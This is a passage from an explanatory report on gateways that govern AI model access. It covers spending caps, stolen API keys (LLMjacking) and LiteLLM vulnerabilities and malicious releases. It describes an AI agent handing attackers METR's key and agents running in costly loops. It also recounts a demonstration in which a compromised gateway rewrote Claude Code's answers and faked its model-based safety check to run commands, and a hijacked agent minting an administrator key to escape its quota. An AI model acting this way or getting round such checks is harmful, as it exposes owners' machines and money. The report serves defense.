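Individual developers belong to one of three tiers, each with a larger allowance than the last. Developers whose usage qualifies them can apply for a higher tier themselves. The promotion expires automatically, which keeps extra allowances from accumulating.

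### How PayPal introduces a new rule

Because a new budget can block people at once, PayPal tests budgets before enforcing them. The usual sequence is this:

1. An administrator writes the rule, and the software checks it against all the active ones. It rejects a monthly cap that is lower than the weekly cap, for example.
2. The administrator can run a draft against current spending to see whom it would affect.
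3. If a business unit proposes the cap, a platform administrator usually has to approve it. Nobody can approve their own request, and an approval can apply only to the exact version the reviewer saw.
4. The rule runs in shadow mode, so it blocks nothing yet, but people can see their usage.
5. The administrators turn on enforcement.

A cap doesn't protect anyone while it is in shadow mode. PayPal's main enforcement switch covers all ordinary budgets, so turning it off to test one new cap would suspend the others too. Each pilot has its own switch, so a company can test a new budget on a few groups while the old ones stay in force. Cloudflare similarly advises its customers to start with a high limit in monitoring mode and learn their normal usage first.

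Under a typical rule, PayPal also emails people when they reach 90% of their allowance, then blocks them and emails them again at 100%. Each person gets only one email per threshold, however many requests they send after crossing it. Every response from the gateway includes the person's current usage, which coding tools can display as a status line.

### When part of the gateway fails

The access and spending decisions happen in a separate program, the control service, which reads each request before the proxy forwards it. PayPal chose what should happen if this or another part breaks:

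| Failure | What happens to requests |
|---|---|
| The control service is down | The gateway refuses them |
| An access rule causes an error | The gateway refuses them |
| A spending rule causes an error | The gateway refuses them, or only logs the error in shadow mode |
| A check for sensitive data cannot finish | The gateway does not send them to the provider |
| An update to the rules fails to load | The last working version stays in force |
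| The service that collects statistics is down | They continue as usual |

The first four rows fail closed, so an outage of the control service would stop ordinary AI requests across the company. PayPal reports 99.999% availability by its internal measure, which would allow about five minutes of downtime a year.

Keeping the last working rules when an update fails to load avoids an outage, but if the update was meant to remove somebody's access, that person can still use the model. The management software shows which version administrators have saved and which version the gateway is enforcing, so a careful administrator can notice when they differ.

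### The latency benchmark

A gateway that slows every request gives people a reason to avoid it. Sasidharan and colleagues measured how much time their gateway adds, using simulated users and a simulated model provider that always responded in 110 milliseconds. They ran five-minute tests on two and then four small servers, each with four virtual processors, and with 1,000 and then 2,000 simulated users.

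The gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and the delay was 11 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests. Doubling the load on two servers, from about 1,100 to about 2,260 requests a second, didn't change these figures, and no request failed. For comparison, PayPal's busiest single workload has peaked at 60,000 requests a minute, or 1,000 a second.

The test leaves out several things that could slow a real request:

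- All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could confirm their identity from memory after the first request. Real traffic comes from thousands of people.
- The clock stopped when the provider began to respond, so the result excludes the work of translating a long answer piece by piece.
- The delay in production depends on which policies and features apply. A check for sensitive data, for example, runs a detection model on the prompt.
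- The simulated users ran in the same computing cluster as the gateway.

The tests also did not push the gateway to its limit, so they leave open how it behaves when overloaded. The results show that the basic checks need not cause a noticeable delay, since a language model often takes seconds to answer.

### How far PayPal's account goes

The engineers who wrote the paper also built and run the gateway. They are frank about several of its limits, but nobody outside PayPal has checked the figures, and one large payments company may have little in common with a small software firm.

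The operating figures show that a company can apply detailed rules to a very large volume of traffic, but not how much harm those rules prevent. Sasidharan and colleagues do not report how often the gateway refuses a request, how many refusals are mistakes, how much money the caps save, or what happened when somebody misused a credential. A comparison of spending before and after enforcement would have helped, and the gateway's logs should contain the data for it.

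PayPal reports that governed AI traffic now flows through a single entry point. This does not show how much traffic bypasses the gateway, because such traffic is by definition not governed. A better measure would be the share of PayPal's provider bills that the gateway's records account for.

The largest gap for autonomous agents is that the access layers and personal budgets apply only to requests made on behalf of a person. The gateway controls business applications through their registration and records their costs, but the paper describes no spending caps for them. At the example company, PayPal's budgets would cover the 40 developers and any agent working under a developer's name, but not the support agent, which answers the public and is the most exposed caller.

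PayPal's engineers list autonomous agents and tool calls as work in progress. They plan to send both through the same entry point and apply identity checks, policy and audit to every action. Their report is therefore good evidence about managing developers' use of models, including through coding agents, but much weaker evidence about containing an autonomous agent.

### What other operators report

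Cloudflare uses its own products for its employees' coding tools. Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia, in *The AI engineering stack we built internally*, reported 3,683 users in April 2026, about 60% of the company. Cloudflare's gateway handled 241 billion tokens in a month, slightly more than PayPal's gateway handles in a day, though PayPal's total includes customer-facing applications.

Employees at Cloudflare sign in through the company's usual login, and a small program in front of the gateway checks the login and adds the provider's key. Because every request already went through that program, Thakur and colleagues could later add per-person cost tracking and permissions without changing anyone's settings, though connecting the tools directly to the gateway would have been simpler.

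Cloudflare's traffic also gives some idea of how large a cap should be. According to Lu and colleagues, the vast majority of sessions cost well under $10, and the 95th percentile was $20. A hard cap of $20 per session would have interrupted about one session in 20, many of them probably long but legitimate jobs.

Okta, which sells login software, built an internal gateway on LiteLLM. Employees can reach it only from managed devices, and they lose access automatically when they leave the company. Okta gives no figures on use or incidents.

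LangChain began using its own gateway after finding that one developer with coding agents could spend thousands of dollars in a week before anyone noticed. It gave every employee hourly, daily, weekly and monthly budgets. *How We Made Coding Agent Spend Predictable* (Janicki, 2026) reports that costs have stayed within budget since then. However, it gives no earlier figures for comparison, and LangChain sells the gateway.

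The problems Janicki describes are more informative, since a vendor has little reason to invent them. LangChain could not send all its tools through the gateway. In the coding program Cursor, each user had to change the setting by hand, and the setting covered only the chat feature. LangChain now compares the gateway's totals with the providers' records to find spending the gateway misses. Its engineers also complained that a cap without a warning stops their work, and asked for a quick way to raise the cap.

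LegalZoom, an online legal-services company, had that experience with an agent. According to LegalZoom's *One API in Front of Every LLM*, its automated code reviewer took on more and more work until it used up its monthly budget, and every review then failed for most of two days. The limit stopped the spending, but the cause was a budget that had become too small, not an attack or a bug. Nobody could tell which step had used the money.

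LegalZoom then built a gateway that labels each request with its route and model. The engineers found that storing prompts for reuse made up most of the reviewer's cost, even though the stored copies were used often, and that the agent repeated its checks whether or not the results were still improving. A cap alone would not have revealed either problem. After they gave the agent a stopping rule and moved it to a cheaper model, among other changes, each review cost several times less.

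A cap's effect also depends on which spending it covers. Uber limits employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Spending on one tool does not reduce the allowance for another, so an employee with two tools can spend $3,000 a month. Uber introduced the caps after using up its 2026 AI budget in four months (Willison, 2026). PayPal's scheme could apply a single cap across both tools by using one tag for every model, as long as both tools went through the gateway.

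### Surveys of how agents get credentials

Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, and Cloudflare, Okta and LangChain sell related products. Surveys cover more organizations and suggest that many can't yet identify which agent is calling, which is the first step in running a gateway.

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, analyzed 228 responses from IT and security professionals for the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. Respondents could choose several answers about how their agents identify themselves:

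| Identity an agent uses | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |

32% of respondents could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, and 74% agreed that agents often get more access than they need. A third didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

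Long-lived keys also appear to be common. Strata (2026) reports that 44% of about 285 professionals in another Cloud Security Alliance survey relied on static API keys for agents. Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Akeyless, which sells tools for managing credentials, worked with MRA Research to survey 400 IT and security leaders. Every organization used some long-lived credentials for its agents, and only 45% used any short-lived ones, according to Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*. The results differ partly because Akeyless counted service accounts and OAuth credentials as well as API keys.

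Survey results on agent identity depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey reported in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 54.5% of organizations said they require and enforce a unique identity for each agent, far above Baron's 36% for dedicated identities. Another 32.2% had such a rule but did not enforce it consistently. People answering for their employer may be more likely to describe its policy than its practice.

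The best-sampled survey is the UK government's, which draws a random sample of businesses of all sizes, but it is less specific. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, criticizes surveys that recruit only online or reach only companies large enough to employ IT specialists, and both criticisms apply to much of the vendors' research. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found in interviews in late 2025 that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security practices for it. But a "practice" could be anything from a written policy to a gateway, and many of these businesses probably had no agents yet.

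*The agent security gap*, a small VentureBeat survey, found that 47 of the 74 companies where at least some agents shared credentials (64%) had had a security incident or near miss involving an agent in the past year. Among companies that gave every agent its own identity, 9 of 22 had (41%). The second group is so small that the difference could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 46 percentage points. The companies also chose to take part, and those with the most agents may be more likely both to share credentials and to have incidents.

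## Stolen credentials and runaway agents

Criminals who steal a company's access to AI models can use it themselves or resell it, and the company gets the bill. Security firms call this LLMjacking, from "large language model". Their reports show how much a caller can spend without a tight limit, but the firms tend to publish their most expensive cases and rarely say what controls the victim had.

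### Google and Mandiant's report

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes some of the largest reported losses. Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, the company's incident-response business, released it on November 2. It draws on Mandiant's work for victims in finance, retail, technology and transportation, who used several cloud and model providers, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).

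In some incidents, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that the total reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access. Duggan (2026) reports in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* that a reseller called Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. That averages about $2 per call if those calls account for the whole bill, and less if the bill built up over a longer period.

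Duggan points out that Google gives no number of incidents or victims and no total loss, so these figures are not averages. The typical loss is probably well below Google's examples, because companies that stop a theft early have little reason to publicize it. Blackpanda, an incident-response company, describes one such case from June 2026, in which staff at a logistics group noticed access keys, service accounts (cloud identities for programs) and a large virtual machine that nobody had requested. They revoked the keys and accounts and stopped the machine the same morning, before the intruders had got far with running AI models.

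Thieves also try to stay below the limits that might expose them. They test stolen keys with requests for a single token of output, which are too small to trigger many usage alerts. One attacker repeatedly created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, which helped the attacker get around rate limits. The attacker also watched the provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed. A thief who can create new callers can get around a gateway's per-caller quota in the same way.

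The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, when it reported that thieves had used stolen cloud credentials to target ten hosted model services. Later that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that a victim could be charged over $100,000 a day if the thief used Claude 3 Opus, then an expensive model. Google's 2026 figures are for charges that victims actually incurred.

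### The resale market

*LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that Jet Night sold "unlimited" use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google believes the service could profit only by using stolen keys.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), writing for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, describe a similar business in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Bots search the internet for AI services that do not require a login. Two to eight hours later, on average, computers linked to the seller test these services. A site called silver.inc then sells access to more than 30 providers' models at 40–60% below the normal price.

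Someone who steals a credential for their own use might need only a few dollars' worth of model use, but a thief who resells access to enough customers can use everything the credential allows. A company should therefore estimate its possible loss from the credential's limit rather than from what one person might use.

Unit 42 says many providers do not cap the tokens an account can consume, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and bill only at the end of a cycle. The victim might not discover the theft until then. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes a Unit 42 case in which the charges came to nearly $1 million before the victim contained them. This could be the same victim as in Google's report, so the two should not count as separate cases without more detail.

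Victims cannot rely on a refund. Tom's Hardware reports that a developer's stolen key for Gemini, Google's family of models, was used to run up $82,314 in charges in two days. Google first cited its "shared responsibility" policy and suggested that the developer would have to pay.

### What decoys recorded

Researchers can avoid some of the bias toward severe cases by setting up decoy systems and recording every attack on them. Cohen and Fogel's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Attacks on a newly exposed service began within hours after it appeared in public scan results.

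The decoys measure how often attackers try, but not how often they succeed or how much real companies lose. One busy bot can produce thousands of sessions. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect models to tools. The campaign's operators seemed more interested in reaching companies' internal systems than in reselling model use. The sellers targeted services without logins or rate limits, so even a basic gateway that requires a credential should stop most of these attempts.

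Moses of Amazon reports that from October 3 to November 5, 2026, attackers' agents sent requests to Amazon decoys that posed as AI services. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool for security testing, and their requests included their own working notes. Heaton (2026) reports in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* that in the largest campaign, stolen AI keys paid for the agents that searched for more keys. A small quota on each key would have left the thieves with less money for the next search, though it would not have prevented the theft.

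The agents gave a low value to any key that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because many such keys have been revoked or drained by then. Old leaks can still be dangerous, though, since most of the credentials GitGuardian retested after more than three years still worked.

Researchers at Stony Brook University came closer to testing a control, in this case restricted permissions on keys. Heaton reports that they hid working keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 decoy software packages and published the packages on eight public sites. A bot tested one of the AWS keys within eight seconds. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks, and then someone spent the balance in less than 24 hours. Thieves drained AI keys with unrestricted permissions but none with restricted permissions.

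That result favors restricted keys, but how strongly depends on what the restrictions were. Nobody could have spent the balance on the restricted keys if they could not run models at all. If they could run some models, thieves apparently preferred keys that could do more. The weeks of delay are better evidence for short-lived credentials, since a key that expired after an hour would have stopped working long before anyone tried to spend the money. The prepaid balance also capped the loss at what the researchers had put in.

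### Which control would have helped

In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They used credits worth about $600,000, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). METR (2026) believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information, but it treated the theft as a near miss and increased its spending on security.

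An AI agent gave the attackers the key, according to *$600.000 улетели в трубу* (Antipov, 2026). A login check had silently stopped working, and researchers attributed the unusual activity to planned tests. METR was not paying for the tokens (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*), so it may not have had a bill from which to spot the problem.

An alert alone would probably not have been enough, since people noticed the odd usage and found an innocent explanation for it. A short-lived credential would have helped more. The theft lasted about three weeks and cost an average of roughly $29,000 a day. If the spending was steady, a key that expired after 24 hours would have limited the loss to about $29,000, unless the agent also gave away the replacement key.

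If a gateway had recognized the agent by its device, the agent would have had no provider key to reveal. The attackers could still have sent requests through the agent while they controlled it, so it would also have needed a quota. METR's evaluations may legitimately use a lot of tokens, so a single cap for the whole organization could have been too high to help. A separate quota for each experiment could have been much lower.

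A smaller case shows why a request limit cannot replace a dollar limit. In a post on Google's developer forum, *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), a small Polish taxi dispatch company described an attack on July 10. Its account received 1,041,183 requests in 90 minutes and was charged $13,946. About a third of the requests failed with errors consistent with rate limiting, but the rest still cost about $9,300 an hour, a rate that would exceed $220,000 a day.

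The successful requests cost about two cents each, compared with up to $2 in the Jet Night case. At those prices, a limit of 1,000 requests an hour would allow about $20 of spending an hour in one case and up to $2,000 in the other. An email alert would not have helped the taxi company much either, because the attack began shortly after 3 a.m. in Poland and was over by 4:35. A dollar quota on the key could have stopped it within minutes. The only account of this attack is the victim's. Google's billing review reportedly found no evidence of abuse, although another Google team had flagged the project.

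Comet makes a platform for testing AI applications. In October 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive account to enter some of the company's internal test workspaces and obtained 29 AI keys, according to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026). The account had no administrator rights, but a flaw in the platform gave the intruder more access than the account should have had. Cancelling keys when an account becomes inactive would have mattered most, because it would have blocked this route. A quota on each AI key would have limited the intruder's spending, but even at $100 per key, the intruder could have spent $2,900.

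A model restriction would have helped less in these cases. Excluding expensive models could have made each stolen request cheaper, but a reseller can still run up a large bill on a cheap model. Model restrictions matter more when a stolen credential would otherwise give access to a dangerous model such as GPT-6 Cyber.

### A quota applied to the Jet Night case

The quota bound from earlier, C + rT + N·c, helps estimate how much a limit could have saved. Suppose the thieves had stolen one credential that worked only at a gateway, with a $500 bucket that refilled at $500 a day. Eight hours is a third of a day, so the first two terms come to $500 + $167 = $667.

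The thieves made about 17 calls a second. If each call took 30 seconds, about 520 were in flight at once. At $2 each, they add about $1,040, for a total of about $1,700 instead of nearly $1 million. The table shows how other arrangements change the result:

| Limits on the stolen credential | Most the thieves could spend in eight hours |
|---|---|
| $500 bucket | About $1,700 |
| $500 bucket and 60 requests a minute | About $790 |
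| $500 bucket, with each request's maximum cost reserved in advance | About $670 |
| $500 bucket and 60 requests a minute, but the thieves create 20 identities with the same limits | About $15,700 |

In the first row, thieves who sent more requests at once could exceed the limit by more. The request limit prevents this by allowing at most 60 requests to be in progress at a time. The $2 is also an average, but the bound depends on the highest cost of a single request, so thieves could raise the first two figures by saving their most expensive requests for the end.

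The bucket's size depends on what the credential's rightful owner needs. A program that legitimately uses $20,000 a day would need a bucket of about that size, and thieves could then spend almost $28,000 in eight hours. That would be a small part of the reported bill, but a painful loss for many companies. Splitting the program's work among several credentials with smaller quotas would reduce the loss if only one of them leaked.

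### Agents that overspend without an attacker

The overspending at LangChain, Uber and LegalZoom, described in the previous section, involved no attacker, and each company needed a different control. At LangChain, an early alert might have been enough, because a developer running coding agents had no reason to ignore it. If the agents had spent $3,000 in a week, or about $18 an hour, a one-day delay in responding to the alert would have cost about $430. The same delay during the attack on the taxi company could have cost more than $220,000 if the attackers had kept going. Alerts therefore suit slow overspending by cooperative users, while theft calls for an automatic limit.

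Uber's problem was an annual budget shared by many people. The caps it later set on each employee do not keep the company within that budget, because thousands of employees can each stay under the cap and still spend too much together. Uber would also need a limit on total spending.

LegalZoom already had a hard limit, which stopped its automated code reviewer. A lower quota would only have stopped the reviews sooner, but an alert well before the limit would have given engineers time to find the cause. Restricting which models the reviewer could use could also have helped, since moving it to a cheaper model was part of the solution.

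Agents can overspend quickly. An agent stuck in a loop that sends a $0.50 request every 30 seconds spends $60 an hour, or $3,600 between Friday evening and Monday morning. Ten sub-agents doing the same would add $36,000. Alerts may go unread over a weekend, so an unattended agent needs a hard quota that its sub-agents share. A short-lived credential would not help if the agent's software renewed it automatically, because the agent would still be a legitimate caller.

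### Theft that bypasses the gateway

The calculation for Jet Night assumed that the stolen credential worked only at a gateway. A thief with credentials for a company's cloud account can often call models directly, bypassing the gateway and its grants and quotas.

Sysdig describes an intruder who found credentials in a publicly readable AWS storage folder, gained wider permissions and moved through 19 identities in the victim's account. The intruder checked that logging was off and then called nine models through Amazon Bedrock, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1, according to TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes*. The victim might have first learned of these calls from its bill.

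A company that doesn't use AI can still become a victim, and it would have had no reason to buy a gateway. In several of Google's cases, the thieves switched on model services that the organization had never used. Duggan also describes attackers who linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing accounts and ran a model at the victims' expense.

The main defense against direct calls is the cloud's own permission system. The three-layer arrangement described earlier would block most of them, because its organization-wide policy denies model calls to every identity except the gateway's role. Google similarly recommends denying access to model services by default and treating any unauthorized activation as a critical security incident.

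The policy would not stop an intruder who took over the gateway's role or the account that manages the policy. An intruder who can move through 19 identities might well reach the gateway's role if it is in the same account. Running the gateway in a separate account that few people can change makes this harder.

A cloud policy also does not cover a provider key that a company bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. For that key, the last defense is the provider's own spending limit. Suppose the example company's developers share a bucket of $500 that refills at $500 a month, its code-review agent has one of $40 that refills at $40 a day, and its support agent has one of $10 that refills at $10 a day. Leaving aside requests in flight, together they can spend at most

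$1,000 + $1,240 + $310 = $2,550 in 30 days.

If all 42 callers share one provider account, the company could set that account's monthly limit at $3,000. The limit would rarely interrupt legitimate work, and a thief with the provider's key could spend little more than $3,000 in a month. But the thief could also spend it all on the first day, leaving every caller without a model until the limit reset or the company raised it.

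The company would therefore need to protect the provider's key most carefully in the gateway, the one place that has to store it. According to Heaton, the ARTEX agents concentrated on tools that hold keys for several providers, and tried to get in with LiteLLM's default administrator key.

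## Flaws in the gateway itself

Every grant and quota described so far depends on the gateway to enforce it. An attacker who takes over the gateway can use all its provider keys, remove any limit and read the prompts that pass through. In 2026, researchers published several serious flaws in the LiteLLM gateway, and attackers twice inserted malicious code into its releases. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments, according to data from the security company Wiz.

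### A restriction that worked as a permission

An ordinary LiteLLM user can create virtual keys and give each one a list of the gateway functions it may use. The list is supposed to restrict what the key can do. For example, a developer could create a key that can send prompts but cannot create more keys.

Before version 1.83.14, LiteLLM stored this list without checking that the user had permission for everything on it, according to NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The missing check would have mattered little if the list could only narrow a key. However, Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that the gateway consulted the list twice. Let R be the functions that the user's role allows and A the functions on the key's list. One check let a request through if the function was in R or in A. Another then required it to be in A. The key could therefore use

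(R ∪ A) ∩ A = A

when it should have been able to use only R ∩ A. An ordinary user could write administrator functions on the list and get a key that could use them. This is the opposite of attenuation, which never lets a copy of a permission exceed the original.

Obsidian, which sells security for business software, combined this flaw with two others. One let users change their own role to administrator, and the other let them run their own code on the gateway's server. Obsidian rates the combination 9.9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

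Obsidian reported the flaws on February 19. BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, completed the fixes in version 1.83.14, which came out on April 25 according to Obsidian and on May 2 according to The Hacker News. The flaw in key creation entered the public database on May 21, so companies that updated promptly had the fix before most attackers could learn of the flaw. The Hacker News describes the combined attack as a demonstration, not something criminals had used.

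The flaw could have removed the limits on a hijacked agent, because an attacker needed only an ordinary user's access. For example, the example company's support agent might have had a $10 daily quota, an ordinary user's key, and a tool that could send web requests. If the company ran an affected version, a customer who hijacked the agent could presumably have made it create an administrator key and used that key to get around the quota.

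### Related flaws and known attacks

Several other LiteLLM flaws also gave ordinary users too much power or let in people with no account at all:

| Flaw | What it allowed | Severity | Fixed in | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-47101 | Ordinary users could create keys with administrator functions | 9.9 in combination | 1.83.14 | None reported |
| CVE-2026-47102 | Users could make themselves administrators | 8.7 | 1.83.10 | None reported |
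| CVE-2026-35029 | Ordinary users could change the gateway's configuration | 8.7 | 1.83.0 | None reported |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Anyone with a key could run commands on the server | 8.7 | 1.83.7 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Outsiders could read the database | 9.3 | 1.83.7 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-145672 | Outsiders could read files on the server | 10.0 | 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5 | None as of December 6 |

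Both the configuration flaw and the command flaw arose because the gateway checked that the caller had a valid key but not that the caller was an administrator (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-2597*, 2026; MITRE, *LiteLLM*, 2026). For the configuration flaw, Palmer's *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (2026) gives 1.83.9 as the first safe version because that release also fixes a flaw that could expose provider keys.

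The database flaw was more dangerous because exploiting it required no valid key. LiteLLM looks up each caller's key in a database, and affected versions inserted the text of the key into the database command. An outsider could therefore replace the key with text that the database would treat as part of the command. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an attacker could read and perhaps change the database, and so gain access to the credentials the gateway manages.

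*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports from Sysdig's monitoring that an attacker tried this 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's global list of advisories. The attacker directly targeted the tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker obtained a working credential and used it.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, includes the database flaw, the command flaw and CVE-2026-59822 in its list of flaws that attackers have used. CVE-2026-59822 let outsiders use a made-up credential to reach tools connected to LiteLLM. When the gateway did not recognize a credential, it treated it as belonging to another service and let the caller in. Shriki also saw attackers use this flaw against Wiz's decoys. The CISA listings show that attacks happened but do not give the number of victims or their losses.

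The newest flaw in the table became public on December 6. According to OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10* (2026), it let outsiders read files without logging in, and only one organization had scored its severity so far.

### Gateways left open

Attackers can get into some gateways without exploiting a flaw. Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% of them, or about 295, accepted the default administrator key or required no login. When a company had not set up a login, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator. Aperture's initial grants are just as broad, but normally only devices on the company's private network can reach the gateway.

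The 9.6% figure covers only public gateways, not those on internal networks, and some of the public ones may be test systems with no valuable keys. Even so, it suggests that a company should check its own configuration before worrying about sophisticated attacks.

### Two sets of malicious releases

On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public site for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where many companies keep their provider keys. OSV also has an advisory on the two versions.

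LiteLLM says the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert from England's health service, reports about three hours between upload and quarantine. A company checking whether it installed one of the packages should use the longer period.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, and a compromised copy ran in an environment that also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. LiteLLM responded by separating the scanning and release environments and switching to short-lived publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff also wrote that their investigation had found no way to attack the gateway without logging in, but versions already in use contained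 the database flaw.

In October, attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0, through LiteLLM's official release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when someone at LiteLLM put the master key for an internal agent platform in a public code repository. Staff noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub credential with all the rights of the organization's owner, although the platform needed that credential only to propose code changes.

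The attacker then collected credentials belonging to two engineers, used the owner's rights to turn off protections on the release system, and used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to approve the release. Short-lived publishing credentials did not prevent this because the attacker did not need to steal one. A GitHub credential limited to proposing changes could have stopped the attack much earlier.

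*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malicious code took provider keys from the gateway's database and installed a back door. The code stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. It also reached LiteLLM's official Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the gateway), which the March attack had not affected. Those images remained available for about an hour longer.

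A company that waited a few days before installing new releases would have avoided both attacks. But waiting a week to fix the database flaw would have left the company exposed well after attacks began. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates but install security fixes quickly, after checking the version against the vendor's advisory. An attacker who controls the vendor's accounts could still defeat this check by publishing a false advisory.

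### Control over every agent

An attacker who controls the gateway can also control an agent's tools, even though a model grant does not limit those tools. The agent acts on the answers it receives, and every answer passes through the gateway.

Obsidian demonstrated this with Claude Code connected to a compromised LiteLLM gateway. The gateway replaced a model's answer with a request to run a command the researchers had chosen. Claude Code was in a mode where a model, instead of the developer, checks whether each command is safe. That check also went through the gateway, which altered it to make the command appear safe. The researchers gained control of the developer's machine after the developer had typed only "hello".

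At the example company, the same attack could reach the machines of all 40 developers and anything the two agents can access. The attack does not rely on fooling the model, so choosing a model that resists hidden instructions would not help. A restriction on the machine would help if it does not depend on answers from the gateway. For instance, the operating-system kernel in the seL4 experiment would still block functions that the agent's task does not need.

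### Other gateways

LiteLLM's list of published flaws is long partly because so many people look for them. Its code is public, and Wiz used Claude Code to search it for weaknesses. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) reports that after the March attack, LiteLLM hired an outside auditor and began paying researchers who report flaws. A company that keeps its gateway's code private attracts fewer such searches and may be able to fix a flaw on its own servers without telling anyone. A short list of published flaws can therefore mean that a product has few flaws or that few people have looked for them.

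The same underlying mistakes occur outside LiteLLM. Obsidian found old kinds of web flaws in Langflow and Flowise, two tools for building AI applications, and points out that any service between an agent and its model can alter the answers, including resellers that offer discounted access to models. But a vulnerability in an agent-building tool is only indirect evidence about gateways. A company choosing between gateways should request each vendor's recent security audits and ask how quickly the vendor fixed the problems they found, instead of counting published flaws.

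### Limiting the damage

One precaution is to separate administration from ordinary traffic. The server that handles prompts must be able to read the rules but does not need to change them. If only administrators' devices can reach the server that changes the rules, an ordinary key cannot be used to create an administrator key or rewrite the configuration.

In PayPal's design, a separate management system holds the rules and publishes numbered versions for the gateway to enforce. The gateway's list of models and providers contains only the names of secrets, as Sasidharan and colleagues describe, so a thief who copied the list would not get the keys. But someone who could run code on the gateway might still get them, because the gateway has to fetch a key to send each request.

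Short-lived provider credentials help when a thief copies the gateway's secrets once. If each credential expires after an hour, the copy soon becomes useless. Short expiry helps much less against malicious code that stays on the server, like the October release, because the code can collect each new credential as it arrives. Cornelißen reports that the October release also requested the server's own cloud credentials, which cloud providers usually make short-lived.

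A spending cap at each provider keeps working even if an attacker controls the gateway. The example company's $3,000 monthly limit would still apply after an attacker deleted every quota, provided the gateway's own credential can't raise that limit. Clark writes that gateway databases often hold OpenAI keys with five-figure monthly caps and Anthropic keys with administrator rights over a workspace. A cap also doesn't protect prompts or the agents' machines.

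Several smaller gateways can reduce the largest possible loss. Suppose each gateway has a 5% chance of a takeover in a year, and the company divides its $3,000 limit equally among four of them. If takeovers are independent, the expected loss is still

4 × 5% × $750 = $150,

the same as 5% of $3,000 for one gateway. The chance of losing something rises from 5% to about 19%, but the chance of losing all $3,000 becomes tiny. However, four copies of LiteLLM would share the same flaws and might all install the same malicious release, so the takeovers would not be independent. The company would also have four systems to update. Splitting is most useful when it separates callers with different exposure, such as putting the public support agent on a gateway that has no key for the large model.

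To prevent the flaw in key creation, developers can automatically test that no new key can do more than the person who made it. The test should cover every role and every function that creates or changes a key, because Obsidian found the same missing check in several functions, and BerriAI needed three sets of changes to fix them all. The gateway should also compare the key with its owner's current role on each request, so that a key loses access when its owner does.

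A company that buys a gateway can do a simpler version of the test. Check Point, the security company that reported the configuration flaw, advises customers to confirm that users with limited roles cannot do more than their roles allow. This test would not detect the database flaw or a malicious release.

### One gateway or many keys

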